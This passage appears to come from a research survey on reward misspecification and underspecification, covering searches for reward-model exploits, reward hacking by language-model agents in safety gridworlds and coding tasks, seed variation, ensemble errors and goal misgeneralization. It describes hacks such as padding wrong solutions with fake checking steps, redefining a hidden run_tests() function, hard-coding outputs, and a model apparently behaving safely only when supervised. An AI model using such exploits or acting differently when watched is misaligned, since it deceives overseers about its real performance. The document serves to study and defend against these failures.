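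MAP-Elites sorted the edits into the 25-cell archive described in the previous section. Some edits, for example, added sentences that appeared to check the work, while others stated the wrong answer in formal language. The search tried 45 edits on each of 107 problems. When the solution's score was the average of its step scores, 44 of the 45 edits were exploits, and the largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the solution's score was its lowest step score, only one edit was an exploit.

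The difference comes from simple algebra. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average score of ū changes the overall average by

m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Any padding that scores above the existing average therefore raises it. Suppose the four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.8. Replacing the last step with a wrong answer that scores 0.2 lowers the average to 0.65. Adding six empty checking steps that each score 0.95 then raises it to 0.83, which is higher than the correct solution's average. The minimum step score falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and padding cannot raise it. Using the minimum is not a complete defence, because an edit that rewrites the weakest step could still raise it.

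Shihab and Afrin first assumed that the padding worked because it was deceptive. They tested this with filler that had no content, restatements of the question, and edits that damaged the working without adding anything. They found 47 exploits, all of which used filler or restatements. Similar padding made correct answers look diverse in the mathematics model that Chen and colleagues trained, but here it makes wrong answers look correct.

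The minimum did less well on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. It allowed 19 exploits, compared with 41 for the average, but the largest gain was only 0.020 under the minimum and 0.232 under the average. An earlier run on 67 of the easier problems found no exploits under the minimum, but that result was partly due to the sample size.

### How much the search algorithm mattered

Shihab and Afrin also compared MAP-Elites to simpler searches with the same budget of 45 edits per problem. They measured the fraction of the 25 cells in which each search found an exploit. In a second comparison, they used half of the problems and computed every result the same way.

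| Search | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every cell | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Random edits | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pursuing the largest gain only | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Variety clearly helped, since the search that pursued only the largest gain did much worse than the others. But MAP-Elites did no better than random edits. The 45 attempts were enough to try all 25 cells, so a clever search could not help much. MAP-Elites might do better in a larger space, but Shihab and Afrin did not test one.

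They next trained the reward model to score the exploits lower, using exploits from half of the problems, and attacked it again on the other half. Before this training, 8 of the 54 test problems had an exploit.

| Source of training exploits | Problems with an exploit afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, correct solutions only | 8 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 |
| Random edits | 2 |
| Trying every cell | 2 |
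| Strongest exploits only | 2 |

Training on exploits produced the improvement, and it did not matter that a diversity-seeking search had collected them. The other sources did at least as well with 13 exploits as the archive did with 20. All 20 exploits in the archive used the same type of edit, fake checking, so the archive was not very diverse. The repair was incomplete. After training on the archive, the worst remaining exploit still raised the score by 0.18 to 0.21, down from 0.33.

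The results are mixed on how well the search measures the flaw. The number of exploits fell sharply, as it should, when the researchers improved the scoring, whether by switching from the average to the minimum or by retraining the model. But for the same reward model, the fraction of cells with an exploit ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 depending on the search.

Ranking reward models by coverage can also put them in the wrong order. Shihab and Afrin ran the same attack on a second reward model, from RLHFlow, and found hundreds of exploits that filled all 25 cells. The largest raised the score by 0.005. The Qwen model had exploits in only ten cells, but its largest was more than fifty times as large. The RLHFlow model therefore looks worse by coverage, although a modest safety margin would remove all of its exploits. A third model appeared to have none, but only because the software failed to read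 its scores and recorded zeros throughout.

### Language models in the same gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on the safety gridworlds, where the models read the grid as text and choose a move. They studied what happens when ordinary training starts with a model that is already fairly competent, and did not run a diversity search.

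They first tested four large models without training them on the task. The prompts gave no information about the reward, so the results show how the models behave by default and are weak evidence of deliberate gaming. A high safety score could also be accidental. In a task where a safe agent should accept being switched off, one model scored well because it misidentified the square that interrupts it as something to collect.

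They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The training method samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score better than the rest. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to sail laps and earns points for entering arrow squares in the right direction. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that stepping back and forth on a single arrow earns the same reward as sailing laps. Trained models of every size stepped back and forth in this way.

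| Behaviour in Boat Race | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Sailing laps (a large untrained model) | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Stepping back and forth (trained 7B and 14B models) | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models quickly find a move that earns reward, and training reinforces it before they ever complete a lap. That explains why they never learned to sail laps, but finding laps would not have solved the problem, because the visible reward barely distinguishes the two behaviours, much as in the original vase example. Even if a model had tried both, training would have done little to favour the intended one.

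Absent Supervisor raises a similar doubt. A coin flip at the start of each run decides whether a supervisor is present. The agent can take a shortcut, for which the reward deducts 30 points only if the supervisor is present, while the hidden score always deducts them. A run with no deduction scores about 40 points, ignoring the few lost by taking the longer route. The expected scores are as follows.

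| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | 25 | 10 |
| Takes it only when unsupervised | 40 | 25 |
| Never takes it | 40 | 40 |

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 25 and 10 in two of three runs, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 and 25. These figures match the first two rows. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the scores as narrower for the larger model, but it is about 15 points for both. The larger model seems to have learned to behave well only when supervised, which is the failure this environment was built to detect. It had roughly reached the maximum visible reward, so more exploration would probably not have led it to the safe policy. This reading is tentative because the larger model had not finished training.

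A diversity-seeking search could help in the last two rows. The policies score within a few points of each other, so a threshold slightly below the maximum would admit both. A descriptor that recorded whether the agent took the shortcut would then put them in different cells. Nobody has yet run this experiment with language models.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several simpler remedies. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Letting the model see ten previous steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did a training method that gives credit to individual steps. A small bonus for randomness had no effect on the exploits, while one ten times as large made the models incoherent. Such a bonus rewards random variation in each word a model writes, whereas a diversity-seeking search rewards commitment to another route.

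Exploration did fail in Island Navigation, where the visible reward and the hidden score are the same. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode quickly and avoided further step penalties, although reaching the goal would have earned far more. A 14-billion-parameter model discovered this in one training run, but not in others.

### Exploits that weaker agents miss

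How much a search finds also depends on how capable its agents are. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments and trained agents of different sizes on each. In five cases, more capable agents earned more of the stated reward but did worse on the true objective. In four of those five, the decline was sudden and came with a change in the agent's behaviour.

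One of these rewards has the same flaw as the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, where a reward for average speed taught automated cars to block the on-ramps. Blocking the ramps kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving. Only the larger networks learned to do this, while small networks learned to merge with little disruption. An investigator who built an archive from small networks might therefore find several ways of merging and conclude that the reward was sound. That conclusion might be correct for networks of that size, but it would not apply to larger ones trained later.

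Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a policy that people had judged acceptable. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time in a pandemic task, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Every detector they report fell below 60% on at least one task. The tests used only 10 to 23 policies each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a large difference in behaviour was clearly not a reliable sign of harm.

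Later work supports the point about capability. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle in the game NetHack. It learned to take a drug that made its character hallucinate. The environment checked only whether the Oracle's image was next to the agent, so a hallucinated Oracle counted as success. Earlier algorithms used the same environment but did not find this exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that reward hacking in a coding environment appeared only in models above a certain size, a threshold like those in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

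But stronger agents do not always game an objective more. In *SpecBench* (2026), which uses long programming tasks, strong and weak models both passed nearly all the tests they could see. The stronger models did better on hidden tests, but even the best scored lower on these than on the visible ones. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in an aeroplane game, where larger networks flew better and improved on both the stated and true objectives. Whether stronger agents game an objective more depends largely on whether the exploit or the intended task is harder to learn, as in the two evolutionary gridworlds. A search should therefore use agents at least as capable as those that will later train on the objective, and it should be repeated when more capable agents become available.

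## Models retrained from different random seeds

The simplest way to look for underspecification is to train the same model several times and change only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. This needs no search algorithm. If all the copies score similarly on ordinary test data, they belong to the same high-scoring set, and the investigator can compare them on cases where those scores don't determine how a model behaves. Training doesn't reward the copies for being different, so any differences come from ordinary training alone.

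D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model to show why the starting point of a fit can matter. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, but at the peak about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 40% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, its forecast depended on their initial guess for D.

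### Image classifiers and medical models

The same thing happens in neural networks, where nobody can write down the equally good solutions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model already trained on a huge set of images, 30 times. They tested all the copies on damaged versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

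| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. The increase in variation was much smaller for brightness changes and ObjectNet, so the ordinary test constrains some kinds of behaviour more than others.

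Average accuracy also doesn't show how often copies disagree about individual images. Pairs of ResNet copies gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ordinary images from the same categories. In principle, equally accurate copies can disagree even more often. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of two copies that are each 60% accurate but make the same prediction only 20% of the time. This is the smallest possible overlap, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right on at least 20% of them.

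One of the medical cases was a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test. The smaller sample would explain some of the extra variation (287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test), but a statistical test suggested that it did not explain all of it (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

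Another model used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network types, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of precision and recall. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and test closely monitored patients at other times too, so a model can use the timing of a test as a sign that staff are worried. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the scores fell and varied more between versions. The changes reversed many decisions about whether to raise an alert in two versions that differed only in their seed, but the reversals in each version were mostly for different patients or at different times. A model trained without the time of day did just as well on the standard test, so the objective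 didn't require the models to rely on it.

In a third medical case, ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. Accuracy naturally varies more in small groups, so results for small subgroups need more caution. When the researchers allowed for this, only one of the four skin types they tested still looked unusual (p = 0.03), and at least one of four tests would give a result that extreme by chance about one time in nine.

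D'Amour and colleagues argue from these cases that the whole training pipeline (the data, the type of model, the training procedure and the ordinary test) is underspecified. If a hospital discarded a copy that failed on the new camera and trained another, the replacement would come from the same arbitrary process and might fail too. Likewise, if one copy does well on a stress test, the next may not. They propose adding the missing requirement to training or to the selection of models. This need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test, because some of the models that already score well may meet the requirement.

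Their experiments date from 2020, and some later work on language models has found a similar pattern. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied small models that could learn either a rule based on sentence structure or a simpler one based on word order. Models from every seed were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of sentences. On new kinds, some settled on one of the rules, while others switched between the two throughout training, so their behaviour also depended on when training stopped. *PolyPythias* (2025), by contrast, reports highly consistent training across 45 new runs of small language models, with a few outliers. However, it examined general performance and internal representations, which are less likely to reveal differences than tests chosen to separate the models.

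### Twenty-five reward models

Language models are usually pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a task, and each stage has its own random seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between their answers and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

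Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, applied this design to reward models, which learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per size and task. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, they matched human preferences about summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

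Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed when choosing between new answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models picked different winners more than half the time, on both summarisation and helpful-assistant tasks. A reward model also gave lower scores to another's chosen answers if the two came from different pretraining runs than if they shared one. Larger models still showed this gap. Training a language model to maximise one reward model's score increased the disagreement, because it moved the answers further from the reward models' training data.

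Changing the pretraining seed therefore mattered more than changing the fine-tuning seed. No run got through the whole dataset, so the pretraining seed affected which text each copy was trained on as well as its starting weights. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

Some disagreement between reward models is meaningless. Training on preferences teaches a model only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to that prompt does not change their ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented such shifts by adding a training term that holds scores near zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) checked for them in ten reward models built on one frozen language model, with only the final scoring component trained separately. Shared pretraining reduces disagreement, but the ten models' scores for the same answers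 still varied substantially, and constant shifts could not explain the variation.

Newer evidence that pretraining matters comes from comparing model families. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had each model score every possible one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs, which still did not close the gap between either model and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related but slight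 effect, in which reward models favoured text from their own base model. Model families differ in far more than their seeds, so these results suggest that the preference data leave more of a reward model's behaviour undetermined than retraining one model from different seeds would reveal.

### Errors that every copy shares

If copies of a reward model make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. They used best-of-n selection for summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles whose members did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller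 models' errors. A separate language model judge also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking.

Ensembles did not end reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Training an assistant to maximise the ensemble's score raised the proportion of its answers written as lists to about 50%. Training separately on three of the five members had the same result. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

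Lists are the most revealing case because separately trained reward models favoured them even though the human preference data gave no obvious reason to. About 8% of the preferred answers were lists, as were about 8% of the rejected ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes answers into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This complicates the test described earlier, which treats a fault that recurs in every copy as a sign of a structural problem with the data. The fault can also recur because the training procedure resolves what the data leave open in the same way each time.

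Sometimes a bias does seem to come from the data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) trained seven different language models on the same preferences and tested whether adding a short prefix to the text changed their judgements. All seven were susceptible, which suggests that the bias came from the preferences.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two models is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is

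σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, four models reduce the variance to 0.625σ², as 1.6 independent models would. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ², the equivalent of two independent models. In an experiment with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The real figure may be higher, because they had to use another model's scores in place of the true quality, and errors in those scores can't be distinguished from errors the four models share.

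They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the ensemble's scores alone. Suppose four reward models all give an answer 0.9. The answer may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.4 and all four models may have overrated it. The models agree equally in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a human check or a known correct answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion about large ensembles. As the number of members grows, the result of training approaches the best possible one if the members' errors average to zero, but approaches the result of training on their shared bias if they have one.

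Experiments from 2026 also show a limited benefit from combining evaluators. Afrin and Shihab used five models to choose the best of 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, all written by a weak language model that solved only 3% of the problems. Averaging the five models led to a correct choice 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more than using one model alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

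If two high-scoring models trained from different seeds behave differently, the objective permits both behaviours. Agreement is less conclusive, because the objective may require the shared behaviour, or the models may share a tendency that it doesn't require. Training the models to disagree is one way to look for the second possibility.

### When reward hacking starts

Repeated runs can also show how soon models start using a known exploit during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which language models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. Each task contained one of two deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt says that the function run_tests() will check the solution but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own version that accepts a wrong answer. In the other, a program can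 pass by hard-coding the outputs for the examples in the prompt.

Code earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes, so a correct program and a successful exploit both score 3.5. As in the vase example, the intended behaviour ties for the top score, and the training process determines which behaviour the model learns.

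Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They ran eight training recipes for the larger model with ten seeds each. The recipes differed in learning rate, problem order or number of attempts per problem. To see how well a few runs predict others, they repeatedly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The average differences were as follows.

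| Recipe | Difference in median onset |
|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% |
| Easiest problems first | 9% |
| Random order, first version | 17% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 22% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 27% |
| Random order, second version | 28% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 40% |
| Problems least prone to hacking first | 45% |

The average difference was 23.5%, so even the median of five runs only roughly predicts the median of the next five. The 0% for the lower learning rate probably reflects how the researchers treat runs that never reach the 50% mark, rather than hacking that began at the same step each time. They assign the final step to those runs, so a recipe in which most runs stayed below the mark would show no difference. Seeds also affected which recipes looked safest. The rankings from the two groups of five had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean they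 were identical.

The training recipe had a large effect on when hacking took over. The average onset was 96.6% later with four problem orders that the researchers had chosen to delay hacking than with four ordinary orders. Making more attempts at each problem tended to make hacking take over earlier, probably because the model discovers a rare exploit sooner. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset earlier. None of these changes altered what the reward permits, so the timing of an exploit does not measure how underspecified the objective is.

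Deng and colleagues chose the new orders with a simulator they had fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. For the eight recipes, it predicted the median onset with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs. This is promising for estimating the risk from a known exploit. But the simulator sorts every attempt into correct, hacking or other, using a detector built for a specific loophole, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

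### What seeds sample

Models retrained from different seeds are a sample of the solutions that one training procedure tends to reach. They therefore help more with estimating how likely training is to go wrong than with the other two questions about underspecification. If none of the models shows a fault, the sampling bound from earlier applies.

| Independent copies without the fault | Rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
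|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 50 | above 6% |

These figures hold only if the copies are independent. The 25 reward models of each size came from five pretraining runs, so for a fault that arises in pretraining they count as five copies. Larger samples soon require a lot of compute. One run of the larger model in Deng and colleagues' experiments took about 49 hours of GPU time, so ruling out a fault that occurs in more than 1% of runs would take nearly 15,000 hours for one recipe.

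Small samples are especially misleading when runs fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than those in training. Some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. One or two seeds will usually show only the more common outcome, and an average over many seeds may not match any actual model. Plotting every run avoids both problems.

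Testing the model from each training run more thoroughly doesn't make up for having few runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models that had learned to hack their rewards, notes that pooling the test results from several runs can understate the variation between runs. Its appendix therefore reduces each run to a single score. With five runs in each of two groups, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores, so even a perfect separation between the groups gives a p-value of about 0.008.

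Retraining from different seeds reveals much less about the worst case. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because it leaves the learning rate, the optimiser and many other arbitrary choices unchanged. They expect varying these would reveal a much larger set of equally good models. In one example, they varied the inputs instead of the seed, building 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different members of groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models' performance was similar on British patients but varied far more on other patients, and the correlation between the models' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135.

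Repeating the same training procedure with different random seeds can miss many strategies. In the hockey experiment, training from 20 seeds produced only two of the ten strategies found by a search that rewarded new ones.

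## Models built deliberately to disagree

Retraining from new seeds finds only the high-scoring models that training tends to reach. To learn how far apart two good models can be, an investigator has to search for a model that scores as well as the first and differs from it as much as possible. The statistician Leo Breiman raised the underlying problem in 2001, when he named the Rashomon effect. He was concerned with explanations, because if several models fit the data equally well but rely on different factors, a good fit can't show which factors really matter. Later researchers asked how much such models disagree in their predictions.

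### The equally accurate model that changes the most predictions

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two measures of disagreement between a baseline model and its competitors, which are all the models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Discrepancy is the largest share of the baseline's predictions that any single competitor would change. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competitor would change.

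In the paper's smallest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, according to whether they have neither, one, the other or both of two features. The correct answer is "yes" for people with exactly one feature. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, can get at most three groups right. There are four ways to do this, each wrong about a different group. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Everyone's prediction depends on which classifier is chosen, so ambiguity is 100%.

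On real data, Marx and colleagues compute discrepancy and ambiguity with an integer-programming solver. For discrepancy, the solver searches for the linear classifier that disagrees most with the baseline while staying within the tolerance. For ambiguity, it finds, for each person, the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction. The solver also proves a bound on how good any solution could be, and when its own solution reaches that bound, the answer is exact.

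They applied this to 5,380 records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again. The baseline misclassified 32.7% of the training records. They set a tolerance of one percentage point and compared the solver's results with those from a simpler method, which trained 1,100 classifiers with different settings.

| Method | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 17% | 44% |
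| 1,100 trained classifiers | 7% | 10% |

The simpler method found less than a quarter as many people with an unsettled prediction, even though it trained over a thousand models. Marx and colleagues conclude that such methods can detect disagreement but shouldn't be used to certify that there is none. Across eight datasets, the solver found ambiguity between 4% and 53%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that both measures varied considerably with the performance metric used to define the competing models.

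### Listing every good decision tree

For some kinds of model, a computer can find the whole high-scoring set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, did this for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions ending in a leaf that gives the label. The objective is the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and lower is better.

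With ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. The algorithm, TreeFARMS, avoids checking most of them by discarding unfinished trees that can't lead to a good one. Suppose the best tree scores 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, so the threshold is 0.22. If the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01, an unfinished tree with five leaves has a penalty of at least 0.05. If its finished leaves already misclassify 18% of the data, its score can't fall below 0.23, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, so the algorithm can discard every tree that begins this way.

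On a standard test dataset called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random from a statistical model found 488 distinct trees, and three other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these four methods did not meet the threshold for a good tree.

A complete list of good models also supports claims about all of them, which a sample cannot do. In data on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that how often people already went to bars was the most important variable in all the good trees. But a list of 100 million trees can contain fewer than 100 million distinct behaviours, because two trees that test the same variables in a different order can label every case identically. Similarly, the sixteen rules in the vase example produced only six paths.

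This approach doesn't carry over to large neural networks. The number of possible trees is finite, and the penalty on leaves rules out very large ones. A finished leaf also fixes the labels of the cases that reach it, so its errors remain however the rest of the tree grows. Fixing half of a network's weights usually settles none of its predictions, because the other half can still change them all. The algorithm would therefore have no early errors to count and no basis for discarding candidates.

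### Training models to disagree on new data

Discrepancy also misses disagreements that appear only on new data, and this limitation matters more for safety. Marx and colleagues count disagreements on the training data, where two models can give different yes-or-no answers about a person only if one of them is wrong. This lets them prove that discrepancy is at most 2R + ε, where R is the baseline's error rate. If R and ε are both zero, discrepancy must be zero too. In the earlier example of cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier disagree only about new photographs, such as a cow in a desert.

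Two methods from 2022 therefore use a second set of examples that nobody has labelled. The first is DivDis, the method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(hᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(hᵢ, hⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(hᵢ).

L is head i's error on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R keeps each head's mix of labels on the unlabelled data close to an expected mix. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

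Rewarding disagreement directly may be less simple than it seems. Suppose the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head classifies by background. The table shows four ways a second head could classify these photographs.

| Second head | Agreement with the first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first head | 100% | 1 bit |
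| Always gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
| Classifies by animal | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always answers "cow" | 50% | 0 bits |

The head that always predicts the opposite of the first head disagrees with it most, but it still relies on the background. Penalising mutual information between the two heads' predictions rules out both this head and the one that copies the first. The last term rules out the head that always predicts "cow", which leaves the one that has learned something about animals.

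The second method, D-BAT, does reward disagreement directly. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one model in the ordinary way and then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. If the models give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that a photograph shows a cow, the penalty for agreeing is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

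When both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. It falls to 0.20 if the second model lowers its probability to 0.1.

Researchers have tested both methods on images with two cues that always agree in training. In one test of D-BAT, each digit had its own colour, so a model could learn either the shapes or the colours. When the colours were random, an ordinary model identified 12.3% of the digits, little better than the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of D-BAT's two models identified 90.2%. In a similar test of DivDis, every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, two ordinary models reached 34.8% accuracy and DivDis reached 82.4%. Using extra labels to choose between the two ordinary models raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, since neither had learned the right cue.

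The researchers built the ambiguity into these tests and knew that one cue was correct. The results show that training for disagreement can recover a known alternative that ordinary training misses, but they are weaker evidence that it would reveal an alternative nobody had thought of.

### Disagreement that means little

The choice of unlabelled data strongly affects what these methods find. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the two cues agreed in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the cues always conflicted, and DivDis when they agreed half the time, as the table of four heads would suggest. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best setting. Neither method can separate the cues if they agree in every unlabelled image, as they do in the labelled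 ones. An investigator who doesn't know the cues can't check which of these situations applies.

Models can also learn to disagree based on something irrelevant. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling labelled images from unlabelled ones is easier than learning a second cue. For example, if the unlabelled images came from a different camera, the second model could keep classifying by background but reverse its answer whenever it detected the new camera. It would fit all the training labels and disagree with the first model on every unlabelled image without learning anything about animals.

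*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to classify aerial or satellite images. The method blurs each training image with probability 0.3. The heads learn to label clear images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, so that their disagreement can later signal an unfamiliar image. That signal may be useful, but it doesn't show whether the labels were ambiguous, because blurring an image doesn't change its correct label.

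Benoit and colleagues note that deep networks can learn even random labels. For almost any training set, then, some large network will fit it perfectly and disagree with a given model on nearly every new case. The maximum possible disagreement would therefore be close to 100% whether the objective was careful or careless. Discrepancy was informative for COMPAS because linear classifiers are much more limited in what they can fit.

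For large networks, the alternatives that matter are those training can find easily, and these depend on the network as well as the data. In Benoit and colleagues' tests on ordinary image datasets, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second-best cut accuracy by up to 20 points. They could also choose unlabelled data that made one architecture generalise well and left another at chance accuracy, or the reverse. A measure of underspecification based on these methods would therefore vary with the architecture, pretraining and unlabelled data used in the search.

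The investigator chooses the number of heads, so it doesn't indicate how many interpretations there are. In a two-dimensional example, 20 heads covered the full range of straight boundaries that fit the data. On harder problems, Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two heads.

### A coin at the end of every level

A reward can be ambiguous in the same way. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. In the original version, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is always at the far right and is the only source of reward. An agent that tries to get the coin and an agent that tries to go right therefore earn the same reward in every training level.

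In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They did so consistently across random seeds, so comparing retrained copies would not have revealed the other interpretation.

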